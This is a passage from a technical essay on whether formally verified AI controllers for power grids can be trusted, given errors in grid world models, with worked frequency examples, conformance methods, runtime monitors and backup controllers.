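Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers build by hand to reach level 4 or 5, but parts of a grid model would fall short. The equations for a transmission line come from physics, and an engineer can say exactly what the simplified version leaves out. The composite load model is a rough summary of customers' equipment. Experts could audit it, so with probabilities added it might count as level 3. Nobody outside the manufacturer can audit a black-box inverter model that thoroughly. The framework lets one system mix levels, but frequency after a plant trip depends on lines, loads and inverters together,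 so an error in the model of any of them can undermine a proof about that frequency.

### Why grids, and what the UK programme has done

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to developing this approach, in a programme that Dalrymple directed. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked for application areas where the science is settled, small errors in the starting conditions don't overwhelm the predictions, and AI isn't used because it is unreliable. ARIA also wanted an existing control method for comparison. Its examples included dispatching power in real time and keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

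*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains that operators keep spare plants running at part load, and often run gas or coal plants when renewable power is available, because they don't know in detail how close the grid is to a blackout. Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year, while ARIA (2024) gave a figure of £7 billion for 2022/3. Much of any saving would have to come from running the grid with smaller margins.

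The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised systems. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million, and expanded its toolkit for writing models and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that electricity grids and other infrastructure depend on.

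The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026 and starts with cybersecurity. It still lists energy dispatch, grid modelling and transmission planning as possible applications. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of its call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Software is also an easier place to start, because a proof about a firewall can cover every possible sequence of incoming data and so needs much less of a world model than a proof about a grid.

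ARIA did pay for some work on grids through SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with AI. According to ZERO Institute's *SAGEflex*, grid operators haven't adopted such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two outputs from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices while allowing for uncertainty and network limits. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in AI data centres, so that the centres can help support the grid's frequency. Neither entry mentions a safety proof, although one aim of the project is to make its software work with ARIA's verification tools.

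### How the model enters the proof

Ammann's thesis acknowledges that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. It suggests using certificates instead, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function.

Write the model of the grid and its controller as $dx/dt=f(x)$, and suppose that the grid should return to a steady state $x^*$ after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at $x^*$, positive at every other state in some region around it, and satisfies

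$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0\qquad\text{for every } x\neq x^* \text{ in the region}$$

$V$ works like height on a landscape. The condition means the state always moves downhill, so if it starts low enough in the region, it ends up at $x^*$. An AI system can search for $V$ by any method, because a small, trusted program can check the result.

However, the condition contains $f$, which is the engineers' model. If the real grid follows $f(x)+\delta(x)$, the same function proves stability only where

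$$\nabla V(x)\cdot\delta(x)<-\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$$

The right side is how fast $V$ falls in the model. The certificate still works if the model's error pushes $V$ up more slowly than that. If the error is larger, the certificate can fail, and rechecking the original proof won't reveal the problem.

The positive-sequence model of Kauaʻi's grid didn't reproduce the oscillation of 2021. An engineer might have found a valid stability certificate for that model, and the grid would still have oscillated.

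### From past events to a guarantee

These points lead to an argument against certifying a controller on the strength of past disturbances:

1. A safety proof holds relative to a world model.
2. The evidence for the world model is its fit to past disturbances.
3. That fit constrains only the parts of the model that those disturbances exercised.
4. The guarantee is meant to cover events that exercise other parts too.
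5. Fit to past disturbances therefore cannot certify the guarantee by itself.

Supporters of the framework accept that a proof is relative to a model. Dalrymple writes that the guarantee applies only where the setting is consistent with the mathematical model. People disagree about how much this matters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, since developers must then convince people that the world model matches reality.

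*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had verified that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. By an estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80 percent.

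Spain's voltage-control plans assumed that every plant would comply. That assumption was false on the day of the blackout, so a controller whose safety proof relied on it would have had no valid guarantee, even if the proof itself had no errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because an auditor who found "every plant absorbs the required reactive power" among the assumptions could have asked for evidence. But human operators also depend on models, and they keep reserves that protect the grid when the models are wrong. If they trust a proof enough to give up some of those reserves, an error in the model becomes more dangerous.

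The second premise is too strong, because engineers also rely on physics and on the equipment's documented settings. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grid control.

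Recent grid failures rarely involved unsolved science. At Odessa, many models left out the solar plants' real protection settings. In Virginia, engineers had not expected backup systems to count voltage dips. Dickson's essay describes the similar difficulty of knowing whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof. It concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection.

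Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could work for a solar plant if its owner had to show which firmware version was running, but not for a city's air conditioners, so engineers would still depend heavily on recordings to model customers' equipment.

The stall parameters in the Brookhaven simulations support the third premise, as long as it isn't read too strictly. A model can still predict an unrecorded event if that event depends on the same combinations of parameters as the recorded ones.

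A developer could avoid the fourth premise by guaranteeing less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a controller for limited periods, with a backup system ready in case the world model proves inaccurate. A guarantee that covered only familiar conditions would still be useful, because operators pay for balancing every day. But contingencies happen without warning. If two plants trip, the controller has already set the reserves for that hour, and those reserves largely determine what happens next.

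Dalrymple also wants the guarantee to cover unfamiliar conditions. The article's case against testing includes a combination that testers might not have tried: an overheating transformer, an unexpected heatwave and a drop in renewable output from cloud cover. The disturbances that engineers used to tune the world model may not include this combination either.

### A controller that changes its own conditions

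Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift. A grid controller that saves money by trimming reserves would cause such a shift by design.

The earlier models A and B, with governor responses of 19 and 17 and load dampings of 1 and 3, show what can go wrong. Suppose that the real grid behaves like model A but the controller's world model is model B. The controller has to keep the settled frequency at 59.5 Hz or higher after a loss of 0.09 per unit, and it saves money by keeping as little governor response in service as possible. If $s$ is the share in service, the requirement is

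$$\frac{60\times0.09}{17s+3}\le0.5$$

which holds when $s$ is at least 0.46. The controller therefore keeps 46 percent in service, and its proof is correct. On the real grid the same loss causes a drop of

$$\frac{60\times0.09}{19\times0.46+1}\approx0.55\ \text{Hz}$$

so frequency settles at about 59.45 Hz and relays disconnect customers.

Human operators who always kept at least 90 percent of the governor response in service could have used model B for decades without trouble, because in that range its predictions barely differ from model A's. The controller's savings, however, come from running the grid in conditions where the two models' predictions differ substantially.

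Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, points out that an optimiser can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The same can happen with a model that engineers have tuned.

Suppose a controller compares 1,000 plans every hour and picks the cheapest one that its model rates as safe. The model is wrong about only one plan, which looks safe and cheapest because the model leaves out a hazard. The controller will choose that plan every time, while an engineer who checks one plan at random has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The model's accuracy on typical plans is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans the controller selects.

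### Proving safety for a set of models

The framework has a good answer to the example with models A and B, which is to prove safety for a whole set of models. Ammann explains in a reply to critics that a model can be sound without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be.

For the grid, the engineer could let load damping $D$ take any value from 0 to 4, with the sum of the two parameters fixed at 20. When a share $s$ of the governor response is in service, the total response is

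$$(20-D)s+D=20s+D(1-s)$$

This is smallest when $D$ is zero, so the controller is safe for every model in the set if $20s$ is at least 10.8. The controller then has to keep 54 percent of the governor response in service, and frequency on the real grid drops by 0.48 Hz, which is within the limit. The extra eight percentage points of governor response keep the grid safe even though the recordings can't determine load damping.

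So the argument from past disturbances doesn't rule out a useful guarantee, but it means that somebody has to justify the set, including the range for $D$, which the recordings don't supply.

All the models in this set also share one equation, and the set leaves out disturbances that make solar plants cut their output too, as at Odessa. The total loss might then be 0.12 per unit, and with 54 percent of the governor response in service, the real grid's frequency would drop by 0.64 Hz. An engineer who thinks of this case can add it to the set, and the controller then has to keep 72 percent of the response in service. But if the set includes losses above about 0.167 per unit, frequency can settle below 59.5 Hz even with every governor working, and no controller can pass.

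Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find a set between these extremes. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being empty, and described the whole approach as vaporware that needs a demonstration project. This doubt seems too pessimistic for the frequency drop after a plant trip, which depends largely on a few numbers. It is more persuasive for voltage, which depends on thousands of protection settings and on whatever customers have plugged in.

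Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, replied in the same discussion that engineers in every field simplify a complicated world until they can handle it. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as they intend. But a chip maker decides what goes on the chip, while a grid operator depends on hundreds of companies to follow its rules.

Supporters also rely on checking measurements against the world model while the controller is running. If the two stop agreeing, a more cautious backup controller takes over. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but the design makes sense because the proof assumes the world model is accurate, and the check tests that assumption.

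The main problem with these checks on a grid is that a backup controller may have only tens of milliseconds to act after a trip like the one on Kauaʻi. It can also use only the reserves that the main controller has left in service.

### Cheaper proofs and the remaining work

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce in 2026, so more now depends on whether the model is right. In his thesis, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, their trustworthiness will depend mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

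Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling. Ammann, replying to critics, is more hopeful and describes AI assistants that would suggest parts of a model and generate surprising counterexamples, while human experts stayed responsible for the result. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument doesn't help much with a grid, because a controller can cause a blackout by mistake, without an accurate model.

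In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues tested how well language models can write world models from descriptions in ordinary language. They asked five of them to model nine simple games, for which the researchers had written reference models, and collected 135 attempts. All but one ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The most common fault was structure that the reference model didn't contain.

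Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two people can reasonably divide the same game into different states. The language models also had their reasoning turned off and might do better with it on. Even so, a verifier could check a controller against any of the 134 working models, and the check wouldn't show which models described the wrong game.

### Where would the error rate come from?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for carrying doubt about the model over to the guarantee. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that a proof shows the controller to be safe for $n$ steps relative to the model. The probability that it will be safe in the real world is then at least

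$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A controller that makes one decision an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year.

| Chance that the model is wrong in a given hour | Guaranteed chance of a safe year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.1% |
| 1 in 88 million | 99.99% |

The last row corresponds to a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the standard that Dalrymple cites for nuclear safety systems. All these figures are lower limits, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a violation. But they assume that the chance of an error in each hour is still $\varepsilon$ given that the model was right in every earlier hour. If $\varepsilon$ is only the overall chance of an error in each hour, and nothing is known about how errors in different hours are related, the lower limit is $1-n\varepsilon$. This makes little difference in the lower rows, but it cuts the first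 row from 41.6 percent to 12.4 percent.

The formula takes $\varepsilon$ as given, but even decades of error-free predictions can't establish a small enough value. Suppose a model made no errors in 25 years of hourly predictions. By the $3/n$ rule, $\varepsilon$ is then at most about 1 in 73,000, which guarantees only an 89 percent chance of a safe year. Showing that $\varepsilon$ is at most one in a million would take more than 340 years of hourly predictions without an error.

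Most of those hours also passed without a disturbance, so they hardly tested the model. If the engineer counts only disturbances, 375 correct predictions put $\varepsilon$ at no more than 0.008 per disturbance. With 15 disturbances a year, the result is again 89 percent, so changing the size of the step doesn't help.

Both calculations assume that next year will resemble the record. For novel contingencies it helps to split the error rate into two factors:

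$$\varepsilon=r\,w$$

Here $r$ is the probability that a novel contingency happens in a given hour, and $w$ is the probability that the model is wrong about it. This leaves out errors about familiar events. Recorded disturbances provide little evidence about $w$, but the guarantee can still be strong if $r$ is small enough. If a novel contingency happens once a century, $r$ is about 1.1 in a million, and the chance of a safe year is 99 percent even if the model is certain to be wrong about it.

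But the controller can raise $r$. An ordinary plant trip becomes a novel contingency if it happens while only 46 percent of the governor response is in service and nobody has recorded a trip under those conditions. If the controller runs the grid that way all year, all 15 of the year's disturbances could be novel. Even a 1 percent chance of the model being wrong about each one would lower the guaranteed chance of a safe year to 86 percent.

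## Evidence and safeguards beyond recorded disturbances

A utility can check its model without waiting for a disturbance. Its engineers can test the equipment directly, and they can put the model through harder tests than a comparison with one more recording. Controller designers can also assume that the model has errors and leave a margin for them.

### Testing the equipment

A staged test puts a generator through a planned series of changes. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues list tests of the generator itself (for its reactances and time constants), the exciter (gains, time constants and limiters), the governor, the stabilizer and the plant's reactive-power capability. Testing costs $15,000 to $35,000 per generator, so testing all 130 generators that Bonneville monitored in 2015 would cost between $2 million and $4.6 million. That seems affordable once a decade, so cost is probably not the main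 limitation.

A bigger limitation is that testing one component at a time can't reproduce a disturbance on the whole grid. Wang, Menon and colleagues report that 60 to 70 percent of plant models failed to match Bonneville's recordings even after a baseline test, but they don't give the reasons. Some plants may have changed their settings after the test, or a stabilizer may have stopped working, as at Grand Coulee. The models might have been worse without staged tests, but even a tested plant can behave in ways its model doesn't predict.

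A staged test can also answer a question that recordings leave open. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Primary Frequency Response Test Guidelines for Semi-Scheduled Plant* require a plant to test its frequency response when it first provides one. In the example with models A and B, the recordings determine only the sum of governor response and load damping, which is 20. Suppose the operator adds up test results from every plant and gets a governor response of 19, give or take 0.5. Load damping must then be about 1, which rules out model B. This assumes that plants respond to a real disturbance as they did in the test.

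Engineers can also connect a real controller to a simulated grid and apply faults that would be too risky on a real grid. *University of Queensland Platform for Solar Farm Pre-Commissioning*, from the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), describes such a set-up, which the agency funded. Power meters take readings from a simulated solar farm and grid and pass them to a real plant controller, which sends its commands back to the simulated farm.

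The main advantage of testing real equipment is that the modeller doesn't have to know what is in its software. A real inverter from Odessa would have tripped on a test bench at its 15-degree threshold, even if no one had put that threshold in a model. But the testers still choose the inputs. To discover that the backup systems in Virginia counted voltage dips, they would have had to apply three dips within a minute. The rest of the grid is still a model, so errors in that model affect the result.

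Hardware measurements can also show how much error to allow for. At the 2025 Wind & Solar Workshop, Mohsen Neshati and Emerson Guest of Siemens Gamesa compared the modelled impedance of an offshore wind turbine's converter with measurements from a test rig, and studied how the difference affects the uncertainty bounds in a stability analysis. Smith and Doyle's validation test needs an allowance, $W$, for whatever the model leaves out. An engineer can use test-rig measurements to base $W$ on data, at least for the converter and conditions tested.

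Utilities occasionally cause real faults on purpose. After refurbishing the Celilo converter station in Oregon, the Bonneville Power Administration ran more than 100 tests on it. The agency reports that line crews set up electrical faults for some of them, including one near the Oregon–Nevada border.

### Probing the western grid

Celilo is the northern end of the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line to southern California. Engineers have used the line to test the whole western grid every year since 1999, according to BPA's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025). They vary the power on the line by up to 20 megawatts in a known pattern for 20 minutes. Later they switch on the Chief Joseph brake, a resistor that, according to a presentation to NASPI (2008), draws 1,400 megawatts for half a second.

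Because the engineers know exactly what they put in, they can distinguish the grid's response from its constant small random changes. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* reports that three major tests in 2005 and 2006 provided profiles of the power swings between distant regions across the entire western grid. The 2025 plan also calls for one test during the spring runoff, when hydroelectric output is high, and another in late summer, when thermal plants supply most of the power.

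Engineers learn much more from these tests about power swings than about how frequency settles. The brake draws almost as much power as Arizona lost in 2012, but only for half a second. Once it is off, the grid has lost no generation, so frequency returns to about where it was. That leaves no settled drop in frequency to measure, and the governors have hardly had time to act, so Models A and B would both pass.

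The safety rules are sensible, but they also keep the tests away from the conditions that worry planners most, such as those in which the grid broke apart in August 1996. BPA runs the tests only when the system is operating normally, no oscillations are showing, and the damping of the main north–south swing is above 9 percent (or 5 percent for a related swing when the link to Alberta is out of service). At 9 percent damping, each swing is a little over half the size of the one before. The engineers stop the test at once if a disturbance occurs.

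### Raising a new plant's output in steps

Australia brings new plants into service gradually. AEMO's *Commissioning Guideline* (2026) gives an example of a 450-megawatt solar farm with new technology.

| Output (megawatts) | What the engineers check |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Protection, communications and other basic functions |
| 50 | Hold point: controller settings and the match with the model |
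| 100 | Checkpoint: stability, because the technology is new |
| 200 | Hold point: a trip at this output could shift the local voltage by 3 percent |
| 400 | Checkpoint: stability |
| 450 | Final hold point |

At a hold point, the plant can't raise its output until AEMO and the local network company have approved the results. A checkpoint is quicker, with results due within 24 hours. If the plant becomes unstable at any stage, it has to return to its last stable level. The simulated response should generally be within 10 percent of the measured change.

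This procedure lets engineers find an error while the plant is still small enough to do little harm. It also gives the operator information that might otherwise stay with the owner. At Hornsea, the owner's simulations had reportedly shown voltage problems at full output, but the grid operator didn't know about them. AEMO asks for simulations of the more important tests before they take place, so it would probably have seen such a result.

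Hold points don't test how the plant responds to a fault on the grid. AEMO considers it undesirable to create the conditions for such a test, so engineers check this part of the model when a real fault happens nearby, which can be years after the plant enters full operation. Solar plants with the settings that failed at Odessa could therefore pass every hold point. Hold points also test the plant only with the grid and neighbouring plants that exist at the time.

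### Predicting before the event

AEMO prefers to receive the simulations at least two weeks before a test. Simulations submitted that early are predictions, because nobody can have adjusted the model to fit the test results.

Utilities could store a dated copy of the model before a disturbance. Afterwards, an engineer would have to enter some facts, such as which plants were running and what failed, and then run the stored copy without changing its equations or parameters. The archive would cost very little and would stop engineers from counting a retuned model's match as a successful prediction. Utilities would still have to wait for unusual events, though, and most of the predictions would concern ordinary plant trips.

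Engineers can test a grid model more rigorously with the recordings they already have. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986), the hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued that a river model should have to pass a test resembling its intended use. Modelers usually calibrated on one part of the record and tested on another. To predict how a river will behave in a wetter climate, Klemeš wanted them to calibrate the model on dry years and test it on wet ones. He wanted a model meant for rivers without gauges to be tested on a river that its developers hadn't used for calibration.

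The grid equivalent would be to tune a model on hours with many conventional generators running and test it on hours with few. Suppose the real grid behaves like model A, an engineer has tuned model B, and readings of the settled frequency have a typical error of 0.005 Hz. If the engineer splits the ordinary recordings at random into tuning and test sets, model B will pass. Even with 90 percent of the governor response in service, its prediction of a 0.298 Hz drop is off by only 0.003 Hz. With 60 percent in service, its prediction is off by 0.026 Hz, about five times the typical reading error, and model B fails.

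Such a test uses up the most valuable recordings, because the engineer can't use them to test the model again after retuning it on them. Passing also shows only that the model can handle the change of regime that the engineer tried. A model that transfers from heavy to light load may still fail when air conditioners stall, and there are no recordings to test it on for a regime that the grid has never been in.

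### Searching a simulator for failures

A computer can try far more contingencies than a grid will ever experience, and it can look for the most damaging ones. Let $C$ be the set of contingencies the search can try and $M(c)$ the simulated result of contingency $c$. The most that a perfect search can find is

$$\{\,c\in C:\ M(c)\ \text{is unsafe}\,\}$$

A dangerous contingency will be missing from this set if it isn't in $C$, or if the model wrongly gives it a safe outcome. For example, even if a search over sequences of voltage dips includes the six faults that hit Virginia, a load model with no counter will have the simulated data centers reconnect after every dip, and searching more sequences won't correct that error.

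*Formal Analysis for Dynamic Stability Assessment of Large Interconnected Grids under Uncertainties* (Yue and Yogarathnam, 2020) also points out that even a very large number of simulations covers only the sampled cases. Its alternative is reachability analysis, which starts from a whole set of possible conditions and computes a region containing every state the model could reach. The paper describes this as equivalent to an exhaustive simulation. The method covers the cases between samples, but the load models would still lack a counter, so the analysis would omit its effects.

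A computer search is more useful when two or more models fit the data, because it can look for conditions in which their predictions differ. For models A and B, it would soon find that the difference grows as less governor response is available. Engineers would then know which test to run or which recording to wait for.

### Keeping every model that fits

Proving safety for a whole set of models still requires deciding which models belong in the set. One option is to include every model that fits the recordings. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a version of this from machine learning called safe policy improvement. The software keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it can certify an improvement under all of them. Delgrange notes that current methods need a lot of data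 and don't scale to general problems.

The frequency example is small enough to work through. Suppose no reading of the settled frequency is wrong by more than 0.01 Hz. After a loss of 0.09 per unit with every governor in service, the instruments recorded a drop of 0.27 Hz, so the true drop was between 0.26 and 0.28 Hz. With $G$ for governor response and $D$ for load damping,

$$0.26\le\frac{60\times0.09}{G+D}\le0.28\quad\Rightarrow\quad 19.3\le G+D\le20.8$$

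The engineer also limits $D$ to between 0 and 4, as before. Every pair of values within these limits stays in the set. To keep the drop within 0.5 Hz when a share $s$ of the governor response is in service, the controller needs $sG+D\ge10.8$ for every pair. The worst pair has no load damping and the smallest possible sum, and it requires $s$ to be at least 0.56. (With the sum fixed at exactly 20, the answer was 0.54, so allowing for reading errors costs two percentage points.)

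Now the engineer adds a recording of the same loss with 60 percent of the governor response in service, in which frequency dropped by 0.435 Hz. This gives a second condition:

$$0.425\le\frac{60\times0.09}{0.6G+D}\le0.445\quad\Rightarrow\quad 12.1\le 0.6G+D\le12.7$$

Model B gives 13.2, so it leaves the set. Load damping can now be at most about 2.8.

| What the controller relies on | Governor response it keeps | Drop on the real grid (Hz) |
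|---|---|---|
| Model B alone | 46% | 0.554 |
| Every pair that fits the first recording | 56% | 0.464 |
| Every pair that fits both recordings | 54% | 0.480 |
| Model A, the true model | 52% | 0.496 |

The new recording lowers the requirement only slightly because the worst case was already close to the truth. Most of the safety came from keeping the full range of load damping values from the start.

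The method can also reveal an error in the equation. Suppose that in a third event solar plants cut their output by another 0.03 per unit and nobody noticed. Frequency would drop by 0.36 Hz, which implies a sum of about 15, and no pair of values could fit all three recordings. Least-squares tuning would have produced a compromise between them with no warning.

Widening the assumed reading error until some pair fits again can make the set of possible models too large. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2025) describes this problem and the opposite one, where error bounds are so narrow that there may be no possible models left. The set also leaves out anything that isn't in the equation, such as a sudden loss of solar output.

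### Making the uncertainty large enough

Another approach keeps one basic model and adds enough uncertainty for its range of predictions to contain whatever the real system did. Control engineers call this reachset conformance. Let $y_k^{(m)}$ be the measured output at sample $k$ of recording $m$, and let $\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}$ be the set of outputs the model allows at that moment. The engineer looks for the smallest sets that satisfy

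$$y_k^{(m)}\in\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}\qquad\text{for every } m \text{ and } k$$

If the model's reachable sets contained everything the real system could do, a safety proof for the model would also hold for the system. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that practical methods require containment only for a finite number of test cases. Althoff (2023) likewise describes the aim in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* as transferring verification results to all previous observations.

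Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, go further and bound the probability that the model also covers behaviour nobody has measured. Their bounds don't depend on the shape of the probability distribution, but they do treat each test and its result as a draw from one. The simplest result of this kind concerns a single number. If an error band just contains $n$ past errors, and the next error comes from the same source, it falls outside the band with probability at most

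$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 375 recorded disturbances, the bound is about 0.27 percent per disturbance, or roughly 4 percent over a year with 15 disturbances. The bound doesn't apply to a novel contingency, because that doesn't come from the same source as the recorded disturbances.

How the engineer adds the uncertainty can matter more than the number of recordings. Suppose the engineer starts from model B and adds a fixed band to its predicted frequency drop. The largest miss in the recordings is 0.026 Hz, with 60 percent of the governor response in service, so a band of that width contains everything recorded so far. The controller then needs

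$$\frac{60\times0.09}{17s+3}+0.026\le0.5$$

and keeps 50 percent in service. On the real grid, the same loss causes a drop of 0.514 Hz, and relays disconnect customers. The band was wide enough for every recording but too narrow for the new conditions, because the error grows as governors go out of service. If the engineer had put the uncertainty into load damping instead, the equation would have carried it into the new conditions, as it did for the set of pairs that fit.

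Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested the approach on a car's brake system, where they modelled a hydraulic unit as a black box from measurements of its inputs and outputs. They also prove that if each component's model conforms, the combined model does too, even when the components affect each other. For a grid with ten power plants, each with three possible firmware versions, engineers would need 30 component studies instead of checking all 59,049 combinations. After a design change, engineers can widen the model's uncertainty at once and narrow it again when new measurements arrive. A grid operator could do this after a firmware update if the plant's owner reported it.

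Measurements of a component describe its behavior only for inputs like the ones tested, but a grid fault can expose a plant to a voltage that no tester applied.

Yue and Yogarathnam used conformance in a grid study. They assumed that an operator has no model of a neighbouring network, only measurements of the current flowing in from it. They fitted simple equations to that current, added a bounded error, and computed every state the operator's own network could reach. They caution that simple equations may not work for a large grid with many kinds of equipment. The experiments in the two conformance studies from 2026 were also well below that scale, using the brake system, two simulated systems and an industrial robot.

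### Can a monitor react in time?

A monitor checks a model while the controller is using it. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, which takes a model with a safety proof and derives conditions that a computer can check at each sampling instant. The main condition is that the model allows a transition from the last measured state to the current one. As long as this condition holds, the proof applies to what has happened so far. ModelPlex can also check a proposed control action before it takes effect, allowing for deviations up to a stated size.

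For a grid, the time needed to notice a mismatch, decide what to do and act has to be shorter than the time until something trips:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{trip}}$$

On a large grid where frequency falls by 0.1 Hz per second, it takes 5 seconds to go from 60 to 59.5 Hz. A PMU sends 150 samples in that time, which is plenty. On Kauaʻi in 2021, frequency fell by about 2.7 Hz per second, even with the batteries helping. At that rate it would reach 59.2 Hz in 0.3 seconds, time for nine samples. If the monitor waits for three samples and a battery takes another 50 milliseconds to respond, about 150 milliseconds are left. Without the batteries, the same fall would have taken 60 milliseconds, and the monitor would have received one or two samples.

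A monitor has a much better chance of catching slower mismatches. Hornsea's voltage was unstable about ten minutes before the lightning strike. In Spain, some large generators had been missing their reactive-power targets on ordinary days. In both cases, a monitor that had the data and compared each plant with its model would have had time to raise an alarm, but someone would have had to be ready to act on it.

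A monitor can also fail to detect a problem until it is too late. If it relies on model B and the controller has always kept at least 90 percent of the governor response in service, past trips will have shown no clear mismatch. When the controller cuts the share to 46 percent, the monitor won't detect a problem until the next plant trips, and if that trip is large, relays will disconnect customers.

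*Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie's review of AI in electricity systems, notes that some decisions must be checked within milliseconds. It finds that work on run-time checks and fallback methods is still fragmented and that researchers seldom connect it to procedures in real control rooms.

### Does the backup share the same error?

A monitor needs a backup controller to switch to. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. A complicated controller, perhaps a neural network, runs the system most of the time. When the system approaches the edge of a safe region, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because testing and verification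 before deployment are always incomplete. ARIA's programme has a similar aim for physical systems. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together.

The safe region is usually a set of states from which the backup can provably recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that the main controller has only as much freedom as this region allows. They therefore recalculate the region for mobile robots as conditions change, so that it doesn't have to be small enough for every situation at once.

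But engineers calculate the region from a model. If that model is the same faulty one the main controller uses, the region may include states from which the backup can't recover, in which case the switch will happen too late. A backup based on model B would also treat 46 percent of the governor response as enough.

Copies of a program share its faults. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where these shared faults are the main concern and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues for backups that use different algorithms or sensors. On a grid, however, two very different programs can still rely on the same estimate of load damping.

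One backup that avoids this problem is a rule to keep at least 90 percent of the governor response in service. The evidence for it comes from decades of ordinary plant trips, which both models predict almost equally well. The rule works only if the handover happens before the trip, because plants that are shut down can't start in a few seconds. After a trip, the backup has to use equipment that is already connected, such as batteries, or disconnect customers.

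Relays that disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz respond to the measured frequency and operate without a world model. They would limit the damage from an error in either model. But engineers chose the relay settings for the conditions they expected, and a fixed rule can do harm in other conditions. In Spain, protection disconnected plants because the voltage was too high, which removed equipment that was holding the voltage down.

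### Limiting where the controller may operate

The simplest safeguard is to certify the controller only for conditions that engineers have tested, and return to conventional operation outside them. In the frequency example, the certificate might apply only while at least 60 percent of the governor response is in service and no single failure can remove more than 0.09 per unit of generation. The controller could then no longer create untested conditions by cutting costs, but it would lose the savings from running with less than 60 percent of the response in service.

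The limits have to include every condition that matters. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot learns in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model rates the shortcut as safe because it has no data on the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. On a grid, governor response and demand are obvious conditions to include, but few people would have thought of the number of voltage dips in the past minute. A contingency can also carry the grid outside the limits in seconds, which brings back the timing problem for the monitor and backup.

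Operators could widen the limits gradually, as AEMO does with a new plant's output. They would lower the share of governor response in steps and wait for ordinary trips at each one, because small trips test the model without putting customers at risk. The table gives the settled drop after a loss of 0.03 per unit, a third of the loss the controller has to withstand.

| Governor response in service | Drop on the real grid, model A (Hz) | Drop predicted by model B (Hz) | Error |
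|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.099 | 0.098 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 0.126 | 0.121 | 4.0% |
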